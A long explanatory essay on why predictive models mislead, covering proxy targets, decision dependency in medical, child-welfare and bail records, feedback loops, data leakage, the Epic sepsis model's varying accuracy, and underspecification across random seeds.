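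The police records are also a proxy. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, and some departments may not record incidents that lead to no arrest. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as White, and some of the people arrested were innocent.

Arrests may overstate Black offending for drugs and understate it for assault, and the error varies from city to city. A developer who corrected every arrest record in the same direction could therefore increase the error for some crimes and reduce it for others. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a tool such as COMPAS, because it uses arrests, can only make racist policing worse, but the evidence on violent crime suggests the problem is less uniform.

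### Benchmark scores as proxies for abilities

Developers of language models rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, to help decide which changes count as improvements. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into the ability it is meant to measure, the task that represents this ability, and the metric that turns answers into a score. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of primary-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

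Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language-model benchmarks. A language model helped narrow the list, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that qualified. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

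Benchmark developers often chose tasks based on what was available, much like the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, every task came from material that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on such material in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show how well a model handles large ones.

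Scores can also understate a model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON. A model that solves the problem but breaks the format gets no credit, so the benchmark measures formatting as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest separating the two by testing formatting on its own or letting the model try again.

Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If one model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 76%, the difference has a standard error of about four percentage points, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. A different set of questions could easily have reversed the order. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that many papers don't provide the analysis needed to support a strong claim, though some of the differences they report may be real.

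The review covers only papers published up to 2024, and it assesses how researchers designed and reported their benchmarks, not how inaccurate the scores were. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. A benchmark can also be valid without a written defence of its validity.

As with cost, the usefulness of a score depends largely on the claim it has to support. A school that wants software to solve primary-school word problems can learn a lot from a model's GSM8K score. A company that takes the same score as evidence that the model can reason about its accounts is assuming that the ability carries over to longer problems with messier numbers. It could test this assumption on a sample of its own accounts.

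## When past decisions shaped the recorded outcomes

Unlike need, for which cost was a poor proxy, death can be measured directly, and hospitals record it reliably. But whether a patient dies depends partly on treatment, so a model trained on records of deaths also picks up the effects of doctors' decisions. This effect of past decisions on the outcomes in the data is called decision dependency, and it can make the patients in greatest danger look like the safest ones.

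### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AU-ROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. Another system was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

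Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors explained that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have withheld the intensive care that was keeping these patients alive.

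The team knew of ways to correct the networks' error about asthma, such as retraining them without patients who had asthma. It still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnancy, for example, might also look protective if pregnant women receive more aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same error about asthma but let people change the weight by hand. The networks never guided anyone's treatment, so the case is evidence of what a model can learn, not of harm to patients.

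Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model again linked asthma to a lower risk of death. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, two patterns the original project had not noticed. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) quantified these patterns after adjusting for the other recorded features. The odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

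The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it can't be checked in these records because their 46 features do not include treatment. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the doctors themselves said "probably", and that people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. Hospital treatment may not be the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that stable asthma was associated with a 35% lower rate of death over 28 days among patients with severe sepsis, a different illness, even after adjustment for other differences between patients.

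Intensive-care records that list treatments provide better evidence. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In records of 76,540 hospitalisations, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death was highest at moderately raised creatinine levels, 3 to 5 mg/dL, and fell sharply at severe levels. Doctors' use of continuous blood-filtering machines jumped at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The dip in risk was stronger than in older records from the same hospital. As treatment improves, records can therefore become a worse guide to who needs it. These findings are observational, so they do not prove that the treatment caused the dip.

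### Risk under past practice and risk without treatment

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Let T be 1 if a patient received an intervention and 0 if not. Let Y(1) be the outcome the patient would have with the intervention and Y(0) the outcome without it. The records contain only one of the two:

Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0)

Models are ordinarily trained to estimate E[Y | X], the average outcome of patients with features X under the decisions doctors made in the past. To decide who needs intensive care, a hospital must estimate E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if those patients did not get intensive care.

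Imagine a condition whose sufferers die of pneumonia 30% of the time under ordinary care and 6% of the time under intensive care. Doctors know this and give intensive care to 95% of them. The recorded death rate is:

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 6% = 7.2%

Other patients get ordinary care and die 10% of the time. A model trained on these records ranks people with the condition as being at lower risk than everyone else. Under current practice, 72 of every 1,000 people with the condition die. If the hospital trusted the model and moved all 1,000 to ordinary care, 300 would die.

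As with the health service's incomplete records, the held-out test would not reveal the problem. The wrong model would score better, because the test patients with the condition also died at a rate of 7.2%.

The size of the error follows from the definitions. Let π(X) be the share of people with features X who got the intervention, and assume for now that the treated and untreated people in this group are alike. Then:

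E[Y | X] = (1 − π(X)) × E[Y(0) | X] + π(X) × E[Y(1) | X]

Rearranging gives:

E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X] = π(X) × (E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X])

The model underestimates risk by the treatment rate times the benefit of treatment. In the example, this is 0.95 × 24 = 22.8 percentage points, the difference between 30% and 7.2%. The error is therefore largest for the people whom doctors treat most often and help most.

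Deleting the feature does not solve the problem. If one patient in ten has the condition and the model is not given that information, it predicts a risk of about 9.7% for every patient, which is still less than a third of the true risk for those who have the condition.

Whether 7.2% is an error depends on how it is used, as with predictions of cost. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should count the lower risk of asthma patients. The insurer assumes that doctors will keep treating these patients as before, but the hospital is deciding whether to do so.

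### Training on untreated cases

If the records say who received the intervention, a team can sometimes estimate E[Y(0) | X] by training only on people who did not. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a study of whether language models notice decision dependency, give the derivation:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality requires that, among people with the same recorded features, the decision to treat was unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. Statisticians call this condition ignorability. The second equality holds because an untreated person's recorded outcome is their outcome without treatment. The derivation also assumes that treating one person does not change another person's outcome.

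In the example, 50 of the 1,000 people with the condition received ordinary care, and 15 of those 50 died. A model trained only on patients who received ordinary care would correctly predict a 30% risk of death.

Ignorability fails if doctors had reasons for their decisions that the records leave out. Perhaps they withheld intensive care only from the 50 patients who seemed mildly ill. If 8% of those 50 died, the new model would predict 8% for everyone with the condition and would still rank them as lower risk than other patients. The model could also overestimate the risk, for instance if doctors withheld intensive care from people already beyond help. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova) states that a team must generally have measured every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. The team cannot tell from the records alone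 whether it has done so.

The method also needs enough untreated people with each combination of features, a condition called overlap. With 50 such people, an estimate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 43%, and with only five the estimate would be nearly worthless. The original pneumonia data had no overlap for the decision of whether to admit a patient, because everyone in the data was a hospital inpatient, so there was no way to learn from it how anyone would have fared at home. The team could correct the asthma weight only because doctors knew something that was not in the data.

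These two conditions are hard to meet together, because recording more features makes it more likely that the data include the doctors' reasons but leaves fewer untreated people who match any given patient.

### Calls about children at risk

Child-welfare agencies face the same problem when someone phones to report suspected abuse or neglect. A call worker either "screens in" the call, which starts an investigation, or screens it out. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive tool to support this choice since 2016. According to Allegheny County (2024), the investigators and caseworkers who later handle the family never see the tool's score.

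In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), Coston, Mishler and colleagues used more than 30,000 of the county's calls, each with over 1,000 features, to train two models of their own. Both predicted whether someone would report the child again within six months. They trained the standard model on all the calls and the counterfactual model only on calls that workers had screened out, so the counterfactual model was meant to estimate the risk to a child if nobody investigates.

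The researchers then compared the models in three ways. The standard model looked better when they used the recorded outcomes of all calls. The two looked about equally good on screened-out calls alone. The counterfactual model looked better when they used doubly robust estimation to estimate what would have happened to every child if there had been no investigation.

Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction ŝ(xᵢ) for each case and corrects it with the errors the model makes on untreated cases. For the average risk without treatment, the formula is:

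(1/n) Σᵢ [ŝ(xᵢ) + (1 − tᵢ) / (1 − π(xᵢ)) × (yᵢ − ŝ(xᵢ))]

Suppose a model predicts that 20% of our 1,000 patients with the condition would die under ordinary care. Of the 50 who had ordinary care, 30% died, ten percentage points more than predicted. Each of them represents 20 patients, because only one in 20 had ordinary care, so the formula adds ten points to the prediction for the whole group, giving 30%. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is sound if either the predictions or the estimated treatment rates are right, though it still depends on ignorability.

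In a simulation of 100,000 cases, where the researchers knew both potential outcomes, the usual evaluation picked the wrong model and the doubly robust one came closest to the truth. Nobody knows both outcomes for real calls, so the researchers checked the models against social workers' decisions to remove a child from home after an investigation. Social workers presumably do this when they judge the danger to be greatest, and neither model had trained on these removals. When each model flagged half of all calls, roughly the share that workers were screening in, the counterfactual model caught 73% of the calls that had led to a removal. The standard model caught just over half, about as many as random flagging would. Its AU-ROC for predicting removals was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.62 for the counterfactual model.

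An AU-ROC of 0.62 is still modest. Removal is also a decision, not a direct measure of danger, so a model could match social workers' choices by repeating their mistakes. The comparison used past calls and did not change how any family was treated. But the comparison is good evidence that the usual way of testing can give the higher score to the model that overlooks the children investigators later consider most at risk.

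### When a decision hides the outcome

Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome that a model is meant to predict. American judges decide whether to release or jail defendants before trial, and Liu and colleagues explain that the risk tools for these decisions predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. If the judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain decision are called selective labels. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give lending as another example, because lenders observe repayment only from people who receive loans. The coeliac model in Guerdan and colleagues' interviews also relied on selective labels.

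Imagine 1,000 defendants who look identical on paper. Judges release 600, and 90 of those (15%) miss court or commit a crime. The judges detain the other 400. The risk across all 1,000 depends on why:

| How judges chose the 400 | Share of the 400 who would have missed court or offended | Risk across all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More or less at random | 15% | 15% |
| They noticed real warning signs in court | 40% | 25% |
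| They were prejudiced against people who posed little risk | 5% | 11% |

The records are identical in all three cases. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 15% risk for everyone, which matches the outcomes of other released defendants when it is tested on them. If a team mistakenly recorded the 400 detained defendants as having committed no crime, the model would predict 9%, and detention would make people look low-risk, just as intensive care did for people with asthma.

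Training on released defendants is the same fix as training on untreated patients, and it likewise assumes that judges had no relevant information beyond the recorded features. People who make decisions face to face often believe they do have such information. *Are We Over-Testing?* examined this belief among emergency doctors. A test that a doctor never ordered has no result, but researchers could see what happened to untested patients in the following weeks. Those a model had rated high-risk developed serious complications or died at remarkably high rates, so the doctors do not appear to have had good private reasons for not testing them. The researchers reduced the influence of unrecorded differences by focusing on situations where patients reached doctors almost at random. The result concerns one medical decision and cannot settle what judges know, but it suggests that researchers could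 find out by looking for a later outcome that is recorded for every defendant.

### Predictions that change later records

In all these cases, people made their decisions before the model existed. Once they act on its predictions, they also change the data that will be used to train and test it next.

Suppose two police districts have the same amount of drug crime, but past patrols have left 60 recorded offences in district A and 40 in district B. A model assigns patrols in proportion to the records, and officers find offences in proportion to the time they spend looking. Of the next 100 recorded offences, about 60 will be in A. The new data seem to confirm the model, and the records keep their 60–40 split even though the districts have equal crime. If the police instead sent every patrol to the district with more records, no new offences would be recorded in B.

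In their 2016 article *To Predict and Serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on drug offences recorded by the police in Oakland, California, and compared the result with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. The algorithm would have directed police at Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac then simulated extra patrols in the places the algorithm chose, assuming they would find extra offences there, and the algorithm's predictions concentrated further on those places.

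Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a more general result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They modelled each patrol as drawing a ball from an urn to choose between two districts, then adding another ball for the chosen district if the patrol found a crime there. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, it eventually receives almost all the patrols. Including crimes reported by residents weakens this effect but does not remove it. The remedy is to give each discovered crime less weight in places where patrols were more likely to go. In the example above, dividing 60 offences by a 60% share of patrols and 40 offences by a 40% share correctly gives 100 for both districts. The study analysed a mathematical model and did not measure feedback in a working police department.

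In medicine, feedback can make a harmful model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with terminal cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and continues treating only the patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

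To put invented numbers on this, take 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Because the model sorts people into only two groups, its AU-ROC is the average of two shares, the share of survivors whose tumours grow slowly and the share of those who die whose tumours grow fast. Before the change, it is:

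½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

After the change, it is:

½ × (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 0.71

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's score improves because they are the people it expected to die.

A helpful model can also look inaccurate when a hospital uses it to give extra treatment to people at high risk. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and that a drug given to the high-risk group reduces its heart attacks to 12. The model's AU-ROC falls from 0.66 to 0.53, close to chance, although the model has helped prevent 18 heart attacks. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would keep the earlier, harmful model and might withdraw this one.

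Van Amsterdam and colleagues also considered calibration, which compares predicted with actual rates. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients survive after the change, so a calibration check would show the mismatch. But a useful model would also lose calibration. The researchers prove that a model can stay calibrated after the hospital adopts it only if it changed no treatment, or changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

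Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The rest of their evidence comes from simulations rather than patient data. In these simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AU-ROC by more than 0.1. But doctors do make the kind of decision they describe when treating small cell lung cancer, using prognostic scores to avoid burdening patients who seem unlikely to benefit from treatment.

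A self-fulfilling prediction also makes it harder to notice when circumstances change. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the hypothetical example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it. The record is misleading even when a patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes predictions that change only how an outcome comes about. When doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right.

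*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. To do either, a hospital has to record what the model predicted, whether the doctor saw it and what the doctor then did. Patients treated despite a poor prediction may be unusual, though, because a doctor who overrides a prediction of death has probably noticed something hopeful that isn't in the records.

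## When a good test score does not carry over to use

Even if a team has chosen a sound target variable and past decisions have not distorted its records, a good score on the held-out test may not predict performance in use. That prediction depends on further assumptions. The table lists three, with an example of how each could be false at our imaginary hospital.

| Failure | What the team wrongly assumes | Example |
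|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Training and testing use only information that will be available for real predictions | The features for 1 January include a diagnosis that a doctor entered in March |
| Distribution shift | The people in the test resemble the people the model will serve | The model ranks patients at a second site, where most people are much older |
| Underspecification | Models with equal test scores behave alike in use | Two models have the same average error in the test but rank the second site's patients very differently |

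Leakage makes a test score inaccurate even for the setting where the team measured it. Under distribution shift, the score is accurate for that setting but not for others. When a problem is underspecified, the score is accurate, but many different models would earn it, so the team can't tell from the score how its own model will behave in use.

### Leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared their data. New cases lack this relationship, so the test score is usually too high.

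The most obvious way to get a misleading test score is to test a model on its training data. A subtler way is to prepare the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients had a rare complication. Algorithms often struggle with so few cases, so the team copies those records until each appears 19 times, which gives it 950 records with the complication and 950 without. It then sets aside a random fifth of the records for testing. Almost every copy in the test set now has an identical copy in the training set. A model that memorised the training records and answered "no complication" for anyone else would score close to 100%, but it would find no cases among new patients. If the team had split the data first and copied only the training records, the same model would have missed every case in the test set.

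Leakage can also come from a feature that the model should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether a person took drugs for it. No statistical check can establish that this is a mistake, because that depends on what the model is for. It is a mistake if the model is supposed to identify people who have not been diagnosed yet, but a health service could reasonably use the same feature to estimate from pharmacy records how many people have the condition.

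Other cases involve the choice of test data. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its training and test sets contained different images from the same patients. An autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews that had found such errors and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest version of their list, from May 2024, is on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* and has 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they depend on which fields people have checked. One review found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, and another in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan write in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*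 that the total of about 650 is probably a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. They also caution that an affected paper's conclusion may still be right, even though the paper lacks the evidence its authors thought they had.

Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all of them. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two others had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and a fourth had used proxies for the outcome as features. After these errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. The errors were visible only in the code and data, not in the papers.

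Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough that it overlaps with distribution shift. If researchers test a model at one hospital and claim that it works at all hospitals, Kapoor and Narayanan count the mismatch as leakage. If the researchers claim only that it works at the first hospital and somebody else then uses it at a second, the mismatch is a failure to generalise. The two cases can involve the same model and data and differ only in what the researchers claimed.

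### A sepsis model and its scores

A distribution shift can take two forms. If X stands for the features and Y for the outcome, then:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

A new hospital may have a different mix of patients, which changes P(X), or patients with the same recorded features may have a different risk there, which changes P(Y | X). Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that detected pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays but did not work well on another's because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways.

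The best-documented case in medicine is a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs fast treatment. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It updates each patient's estimate every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

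In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but about 6,100 of these were false alarms. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. Doctors had already given most of the 843 patients antibiotics in good time, and only 183 were treated late.

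Epic's and the University of Michigan's tests of the sepsis model differed in how they defined sepsis as well as in where they were run. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the researchers had used a different definition and had not calibrated the model for their own patients.

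The Epic model's performance depended heavily on the timing of its predictions. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that its accuracy was 62% when the researchers used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports that the AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing, when they included only predictions made before any sign of treatment.

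University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) attributes the result to the model responding to the tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis. This resembles leakage but isn't a textbook case, because the orders are already in the record when the model makes its prediction. The warning has little value by then, though, because the doctor already suspects sepsis. Epic replied that other organisations, with different ways of working, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

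### What happened after Epic changed the model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

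| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alert set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The middle column is better evidence of distribution shift than the 2021 result. Version 1 uses the same formula everywhere, and here the researchers applied one definition of sepsis at all four sites, yet the AUROC varied by almost 0.2.

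Version 2 was better at every site and depended much less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Still, adjusting the model to each site did not make it perform equally well everywhere. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases than it expected.

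Part of the variation may come from the mix of patients. The AUROC reflects how often sepsis patients score above other patients, so it depends on who those other patients are. Suppose a model ranks sepsis patients above people with minor complaints 96% of the time, and above other seriously ill people 75% of the time. At a hospital where 70% of the patients without sepsis have minor complaints, the AUROC is:

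0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.90

At a referral centre where only 20% do, it is:

0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.75 ≈ 0.79

The model handles each kind of patient exactly as before, but its score falls by 0.11. The real figures are consistent with this. Version 2 did worst at the two sites that were each a single specialist referral centre, and Wong and colleagues point to those sites' more complex patients and later cases of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, where about two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. A hospital that wants to use the model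 on its wards would learn little from the overall figure.

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems, so a difference in definition can easily look like a difference between health systems.

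Both 2026 studies share a weakness, because the consensus definition identifies infections partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. In the four health systems the alerts were live, so an alert could prompt the orders that made the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. In Boston the clinicians never saw the scores, so the scores could not affect which patients counted as cases.

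In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2.

### Two epidemics that begin the same way

Leakage and distribution shift are mismatches between the test and the use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can also fail when the test is clean and a model that would work well in the new setting exists, because training may return a different one with the same test score.

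They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average:

dS/dt = −β × (I/N) × S

dI/dt = β × (I/N) × S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes:

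dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

Suppose disease A has a transmission rate of 0.3 a day and people stay infectious for 10 days. Its growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. Disease B has a transmission rate of 0.4 a day and an infectious period of 5 days, so its growth rate is also 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 a day. In a city of a million people with ten initial cases, either disease would leave about 550 people currently infected on day 20. A team that trained a model on some of the first 20 days and tested it on the others could not tell the two diseases apart.

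They soon diverge. Infections peak once enough people have had the disease that each infected person passes it on to only one other. From the equations, the share of the population infected at the peak is:

1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

Here βD is the number of people one infected person would infect at the start, 3 for disease A and 2 for disease B. The formula gives about 30% for A and 15% for B, so at the peak the city would have 300,000 infected people with A or 153,000 with B. It would have to plan its hospital beds without knowing which to expect.

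The equations in this example are exactly right, the data contain no errors, and the model forecasts the same epidemic it learned from. More case counts from the first three weeks would hardly help. A doctor could settle the question quickly by measuring how long patients stay infectious, and D'Amour and colleagues note that real forecasters bring in this kind of outside evidence. Without it, the forecast in their simulations depended on an arbitrary choice, the value of D from which the computer began its search.

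### Fifty models that differ only in their random numbers

Training a neural network also involves arbitrary choices. A program usually sets the initial weights at random and shuffles the training examples, and both depend on a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same systems repeatedly, changing little or nothing except the seed. They then ran a stress test on the models, which checks a specific behaviour that the held-out test does not cover.

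In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the standard test were not reliably the best on the pixelated images.

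The spread was small for brightened images, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A larger model, first trained on about 300 million other images, did far better on pixelated images, scoring 55.5% with a smaller standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the contrast was altered, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, against 0.8 for ResNet-50. More data and a larger model therefore improved average accuracy but did not eliminate the variation.

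In the eye-scan experiment, which was closer to real use, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. They left photographs from one type of camera out of the training data because clinics use different equipment. The models' scores varied more on the unseen camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs (287, against 3,712 in the standard test) did not easily explain the difference. The risk estimates of two models were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in calibration on the fifth, so a clinic with that camera could have received either model.

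A similar test with skin photographs gave weaker results. Accuracy for some skin types varied across ten models, but the variation looked larger than chance for only one type, and the researchers described this finding as exploratory.

For language, the researchers used BERT, a model that many text-processing products relied on at the time. They trained it from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's judgements. For the stress test, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". They then measured how strongly the difference between the two similarity scores correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others.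 It had little to do with how well a model did the main task, so a team could have chosen a model that relied less on gender without losing accuracy.

The five original versions of BERT also differed by 3.35 points on a benchmark for stereotypes. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in design, size and training data. Their ranking could therefore reflect random seeds rather than how prone each design is to stereotypes.

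Underspecification can affect simple linear models as well as neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so a model can use one in place of another, and each of the 1,000 used a different selection. The models did about equally well on British people, but their results varied much more on people with other backgrounds. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

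### Why the failure is hard to predict

Distribution shift on its own often causes failures that a team can anticipate. D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around moles they considered cancerous. The ink improves test scores, so any well-trained model will tend to use it and do worse on unmarked skin. A team that finds this problem in one model can therefore expect it in the next.

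With underspecification, the training data do not force a model to use the shortcut, and only some models will. Suppose a method reaches 90% accuracy on its held-out test. If every model it produces drops to 80% in a new clinic, a team can learn what accuracy to expect there from published results for the method. Now suppose half the models drop only to 89% and the other half to 71%. The average is still 80%, but the team's own model will score either 89% or 71%, and the team cannot tell which from the published results because they come from somebody else's model.

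Approval of one model may therefore not carry over to its replacement. Suppose a hospital checks a model thoroughly and then retrains it a year later using the same code. Even if its patients have not changed, the new model may behave differently on cases that the held-out test covers poorly. Checking a few extra training runs gives limited protection. If one run in ten produces a model that fails badly, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

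A single stress test is also not enough. For instance, BERT models that did well with spelling mistakes were not reliably good at reasoning about numbers. Averaging many models is not a dependable solution either. Averaging the two epidemic forecasts would give a peak of about 23%, which is wrong for both diseases.

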